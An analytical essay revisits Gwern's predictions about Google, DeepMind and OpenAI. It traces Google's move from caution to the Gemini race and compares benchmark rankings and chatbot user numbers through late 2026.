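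Fear of bad output and the wish to protect search are harder to separate, since both would have kept Meena private. Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, helps distinguish them. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that when employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity, executives answered that releasing LaMDA and similar models too quickly could damage the company's reputation. Within months Google had launched its own chatbot, Bard, in what Search Engine Land calls a "rushed" debut. Google's caution was probably sincere, but it gave way once withholding chatbots became a serious competitive disadvantage, even though they still made things up.

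### Gwern's second prediction, and ChatGPT

By May 2022, Gwern too was treating fear as the main obstacle. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he predicted that over the next two years the giants would be "too terrified of PR" to give users direct access to their models. The companies would use the models behind the scenes, for example to rerank search results, and the striking applications would come from startups.

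This described Google well at the time and remained accurate for about six months. Gwern later added a note calling it "the most important wrong prediction" in the piece. He wrote that ChatGPT had created a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the giants into removing their guardrails. He did not blame himself, because he considers such moments impossible to predict. ChatGPT was a somewhat improved version of InstructGPT (a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions) with a more convenient web page. In his view, nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be.

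That excuses him for getting the date wrong more than for getting the direction wrong. He expected startups to build impressive things with these models, and a startup with a popular product would make caution risky for a large company. He had also made the same comparison in 2020, when he asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment. Google didn't react that way until two and a half years later, in response to a product.

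Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, recounts that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business. The timing matters for claim 2 because Google already had Gopher and PaLM, so it learned little from ChatGPT about whether larger models were more capable. It did learn that huge numbers of people wanted to use one. If disbelief in scaling had still been the main obstacle, ChatGPT's popularity should not have changed so much. By 2022 the obstacle was mostly commercial, whatever it had been in 2020.

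Google's more recent troubles also suggest that a lab can fall behind without disbelieving in scale. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company failed to prioritize Gemini's coding abilities. It was preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals moved ahead on coding and agents. This is one anonymous employee's view, but two other engineers also blamed delays to a Gemini model on the neglect of coding, and Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding.

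### Did Google bet the company?

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined laboratory's main project was Gemini. Dean says he had argued for joining forces in a half-page memo. Vinyals was leading work on general-purpose models at DeepMind while Dean helped to steer Pathways and PaLM, and Dean thought the company was splitting its best ideas and its compute. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then a senior DeepMind researcher, says that AI research had been more like academic exploration and now needed "a focused operation". Shazeer's reason for combining the laboratories was that a single very large model requires pooled people and chips.

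Gwern wrote more bluntly in his later notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered a "forced merger" and told DeepMind to build a "ChatGPT-killer". Unlike Gwern, Dean and his colleagues were there, but they were speaking at the launch of a new Gemini model and had reason to make the merger sound harmonious. The two accounts are compatible, because Dean's memo could have provided the argument for merging while ChatGPT made it urgent. Both support the explanation that divided compute had held Google back, since Google responded by putting its chips under one project.

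Claim 3 was that DeepMind would keep working module by module for another decade or two and never "bet the company". The modular programme did not last that long. In 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network trained on many kinds of task, and Gwern expected a larger successor. He later wrote that the merger killed that line of research in favour of Gemini. Specialised systems survived longer in mathematics. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind used one system for the formal language Lean and another for geometry. A year later it used a single general model, which Dean describes as roughly the production version of Gemini with more computation for each answer. Dean still likes the idea of separate modules for healthcare or robotics, but he would attach them to a general model that already works, whereas the programme Gwern described would reach general intelligence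 only after building the modules.

Whether this was the bet Gwern ruled out depends on which company was at stake. Google never risked its existence. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without the best model because it also owns the applications, the cloud service and the chips. Google's leaders did commit to the effort, however, which they had not done in the years Luan describes. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Brin was programming and that Brin's co-founder, Larry Page, was involved more strategically. The magazine credits their return with helping to secure the resources for very large models.

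For DeepMind the change was much closer to a bet. It gave up its separate existence and a good part of its own research plan to work on one family of general models, three years after Gwern wrote that it would not. Google's money kept coming, as he had expected, but ChatGPT made Google afraid of losing it, and DeepMind could no longer be patient. DeepMind relied on Google for money rather than on customers, and Google could change its mind. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Google did not name a new chief executive. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and now reports directly to Pichai.

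## Did Google catch up with OpenAI, or was it too late?

Google caught up with OpenAI in model quality and moved ahead for a time in November 2025, but fewer people use its chatbot than OpenAI's. By late 2026 the two companies' best models were about level. Both ranked behind a model from Anthropic, which was founded after Gwern made his prediction, on the best-known index.

Whether this refutes claim 4 depends on what "too late" means. It could mean that OpenAI's early lead would sustain itself, so that Google would never match its best model, or would match it but never win as many users. It could also mean that OpenAI would be first to reach general intelligence or some other decisive capability.

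### From GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Google responded that May with PaLM 2, which was clearly weaker. It scored about 78% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. CNBC reported that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which would mean PaLM 2 used about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as PaLM. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as PaLM 2.

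Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 and said that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU. That was above GPT-4's 86.4% and just above the 89.8% usually given for human experts. But Google's launch page compared results that the two companies had obtained in different ways. GPT-4 was shown five worked examples and gave one answer to each question. Google had Gemini Ultra reason through each question 32 times and used the majority answer if enough of the answers agreed. Otherwise, Google used the model's single most likely answer.

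Google's technical report on Gemini, unlike the headline, gave both models' scores under both methods. With five examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4. With the 32 attempts, GPT-4 rose only to 87.3%, and Gemini scored higher. Google had designed the second method itself, and Gemini would have scored only about 85% if Google had taken the majority of the 32 answers. The critics were right that the headline comparison was unfair, but the two models were close, which Google could not have said in May.

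Google opened Gemini Ultra to the public in February 2024, nearly eleven months after GPT-4. DeepMind had taken 18 months to follow GPT-3 with Gopher, so the gap was shrinking.

It is hard to say how much of Google's improvement came from extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4, but neither company has published a number. Epoch based the Gemini estimate partly on guesses about the hardware and partly on the model's benchmark scores, so using it to explain those scores would be circular.

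### Google takes the lead and loses it

Gemini 1.5, which Google announced in February 2024, could take in a million tokens at once, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could take 128,000. That August an experimental version reached first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. OpenAI regained first place within weeks.

In September 2024 OpenAI pulled ahead again with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Google released its own small, experimental reasoning model three months later, a much shorter lag than Gemini Ultra's.

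Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the top of the Arena ranking in March 2025. Gemini 3 Pro followed in November and scored 73 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1. About two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red", the same phrase Google had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. He postponed work on advertising and other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

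If "too late" meant that Google could never match OpenAI's best model, events had proved Gwern wrong by the end of 2025 at the latest. Catching up did not require Google's money or its early work on the transformer. Elon Musk founded xAI only in 2023, and its Grok 4 led the same index in July 2025.

### Where Gemini stood in late 2026

Google then fell behind again. By late September 2026 it had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its smaller Flash class, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its best available model scored 41 on Artificial Analysis's index, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Google believed in scaling by then, but that had not been enough to keep it level with OpenAI.

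Gemini 4 Argon, released to selected users on 30 September, also scored 53. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced a new version of the index, with a quarter of the weight each on office work, coding, science and general knowledge. On this version GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon 50, although neither model had changed since they tied, and Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The next day Google took first place with another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, as *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported.

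| Date in 2026 | Google's best | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Gemini 4 Argon, 50 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon, 61 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 62 | Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first |

Google held first place for less than three weeks. By 17 November Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google released Neon a day later, and it came third. Carbon's score had risen from 59 to 60 and Opus 5.5's from 58 to 59 without a new release of either model, so the one-point gap between Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra means little.

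Carbon was not yet public when it took the lead, but Neon was public from the start. Neon also did well at coding, where Google had been weak. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave it a coding score of 59 with Google's own agent software. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 58 with Anthropic's agent software and cost about twice as much per task or more.

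The Arena ranking, which is based on votes for the answers people like, put the companies in a different order. In the votes for 16 to 22 November, Google held the first three places and Meta the fourth, while Fable 5.2 was seventh and OpenAI had nothing in the top four (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). The margins were small. Carbon's 24-point lead over Fable 5.2 means that voters would prefer Carbon's answer about 53% of the time. New models need to collect votes before they enter the table, so GPT-6.2 Astra, then only days old, may not have been in it.

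Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reached nearly the opposite result a few days later. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they thought it was poor at software engineering. They called Neon an impressive improvement for Google but "still overrated".

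Google was therefore about level with OpenAI in November 2026, ahead in voters' preferences and somewhat behind on difficult professional work. Since Gemini 3, the ranking has depended heavily on which company released a model most recently.

### The gap in use

OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users on or shortly before 11 August, when SiliconANGLE published *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The app had gained 350 million users since the previous autumn, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, repeated the billion-user figure to investors in October.

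A weekly count includes only people who used a service within seven days, while a monthly count also includes someone who tried it once three weeks ago, so a service always has at least as many monthly users as weekly ones. OpenAI must therefore have at least 1.2 billion monthly users, and Gemini can have at most about a billion weekly ones. If both companies count people in the same way, OpenAI is ahead by at least a fifth on either measure. The gap may be larger, but we can't calculate it from these two figures. For instance, if 60% of Gemini's monthly users used it in a typical week, OpenAI would have twice as many weekly users.

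Figures from a US antitrust case against Google show how much the choice of measure can matter. In April 2025 the court saw Google's internal data for March, with Google's own estimates for ChatGPT:

| March 2025 | Gemini app | ChatGPT (Google's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 350 million | 600 million |
| Daily users | 35 million | 160 million |
| Share of monthly users active on a given day | 10% | 27% |

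ChatGPT had less than twice as many monthly users as Gemini but more than four times as many daily users. Many people had evidently opened Gemini without making a habit of it, perhaps because Google had put it on their phones.

That has probably changed somewhat. In July 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year, according to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026). Monthly users had only about doubled, from 450 million, so the average user was coming back more often. But ChatGPT's weekly users also grew by about half in the year to September 2026, roughly the same rate as Gemini's monthly users in the year to October.

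The number of people who choose to open a chatbot is a better measure of whether Google lost ground by starting late than the number who read its models' output. Google would look much better by the second measure, since it said in 2025 that more than two billion people a month saw the AI summaries in its search results. But those people had come to search, and saw the summaries whether they wanted them or not.

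On that measure, claim 4 still stands for now. Google could promote a chatbot through its phones, browser and search page, yet it was still behind nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared. Lateness is a likely reason, since millions of people were already in the habit of using ChatGPT before Google offered them a chatbot. The poor quality of Google's first chatbot may also have contributed. It isn't clear that Google has missed its chance, since its chatbot grew from 350 million monthly users to a billion in less than a year and a half.

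### Has OpenAI reached something decisive?

No public model gives OpenAI an advantage that rivals cannot match. Google and Anthropic both passed OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI took about three weeks to respond to Carbon. A decisive capability would presumably produce a lead that kept growing, perhaps because the company's models were improving their successors faster than rivals' models could.

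A laboratory could have such a system in private without it showing up in public rankings. Whether Google was too late in this sense therefore remains an open question, and probably will until someone builds such a system. But no public evidence suggests that OpenAI is closer to building one than Anthropic or Google are.

### Anthropic and the argument from conviction

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper; Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the scaling-law work of January 2020; and Dario Amodei, whom Gwern had named alongside Ilya Sutskever in 2020 as a believer in scaling. They began with a small fraction of Google's money and hardware. By September 2026 their Claude Fable 5.1 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).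 On Epoch AI's index, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Anthropic's success fits Gwern's argument that conviction matters more than resources, since a few people who believed in scaling did better than a far richer company that had doubted it. But the founders had also built GPT-3, and knew from experience which of the many small decisions in a large training run matter. Gwern had warned against underestimating that kind of knowledge, and we can't tell from Anthropic's success how much was due to it and how much to conviction. Money mattered too, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

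Google is a better test of how much conviction mattered, because we can compare the same company before and after it changed its mind. Once its leaders committed to scaling, Google took about a year to come close to GPT-4 and less than three to take the lead. This fits Gwern's view that lack of will had been the main obstacle, although Google also pooled its chips and researchers during that time. But it undermines his forecast, because the more of Google's lag came from disbelief, the more easily Google could recover once it believed. Gwern avoided that conclusion in 2020 only by assuming that the disbelief was permanent.

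Anthropic contradicts the reasoning behind Gwern's claim 4, which was that OpenAI would turn its results into money and the money into a lasting lead. It doesn't directly contradict the claim itself, which was about rivals who rejected scaling, because Anthropic's founders believed in scaling. OpenAI's commitment to scaling depended on particular people, and some of them left to start Anthropic.

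In *Is OpenAI OK?* (2024), written after Sutskever left the company, Gwern said that OpenAI had succeeded with fewer resources than its competitors because it had "taste", meaning a sense of which ideas to bet on. Most of the people with that taste had left. He expected OpenAI to report better and better financial results while it slowly lost its lead, and he thought the field's visionaries would go to Anthropic, Sutskever's new company or Google.

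He had also changed his mind about large companies. In 2020 he thought that no amount of money could make up for their lack of courage. Now that scaling had been shown to work, he wrote, following it took little genius. It mostly required spending large sums, which big companies do fairly well "once the pain finally reaches the elephant's brain". He also argued that knowing about scaling early did not guarantee success. He pointed out that researchers at Baidu had published the first modern scaling-law paper, and asked where Baidu was now.

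*Is OpenAI OK?* describes two possibilities. Either the departures do little harm and OpenAI keeps outpacing everyone, or the company is already finished and it will be "too late" for OpenAI by the time anyone notices. Gwern thought there were few possibilities in between, but the situation in late 2026 looks like one of them. OpenAI has lost its clear lead in models, as he feared, though it still has the most popular chatbot and a model that comes first or second in several of the main rankings.
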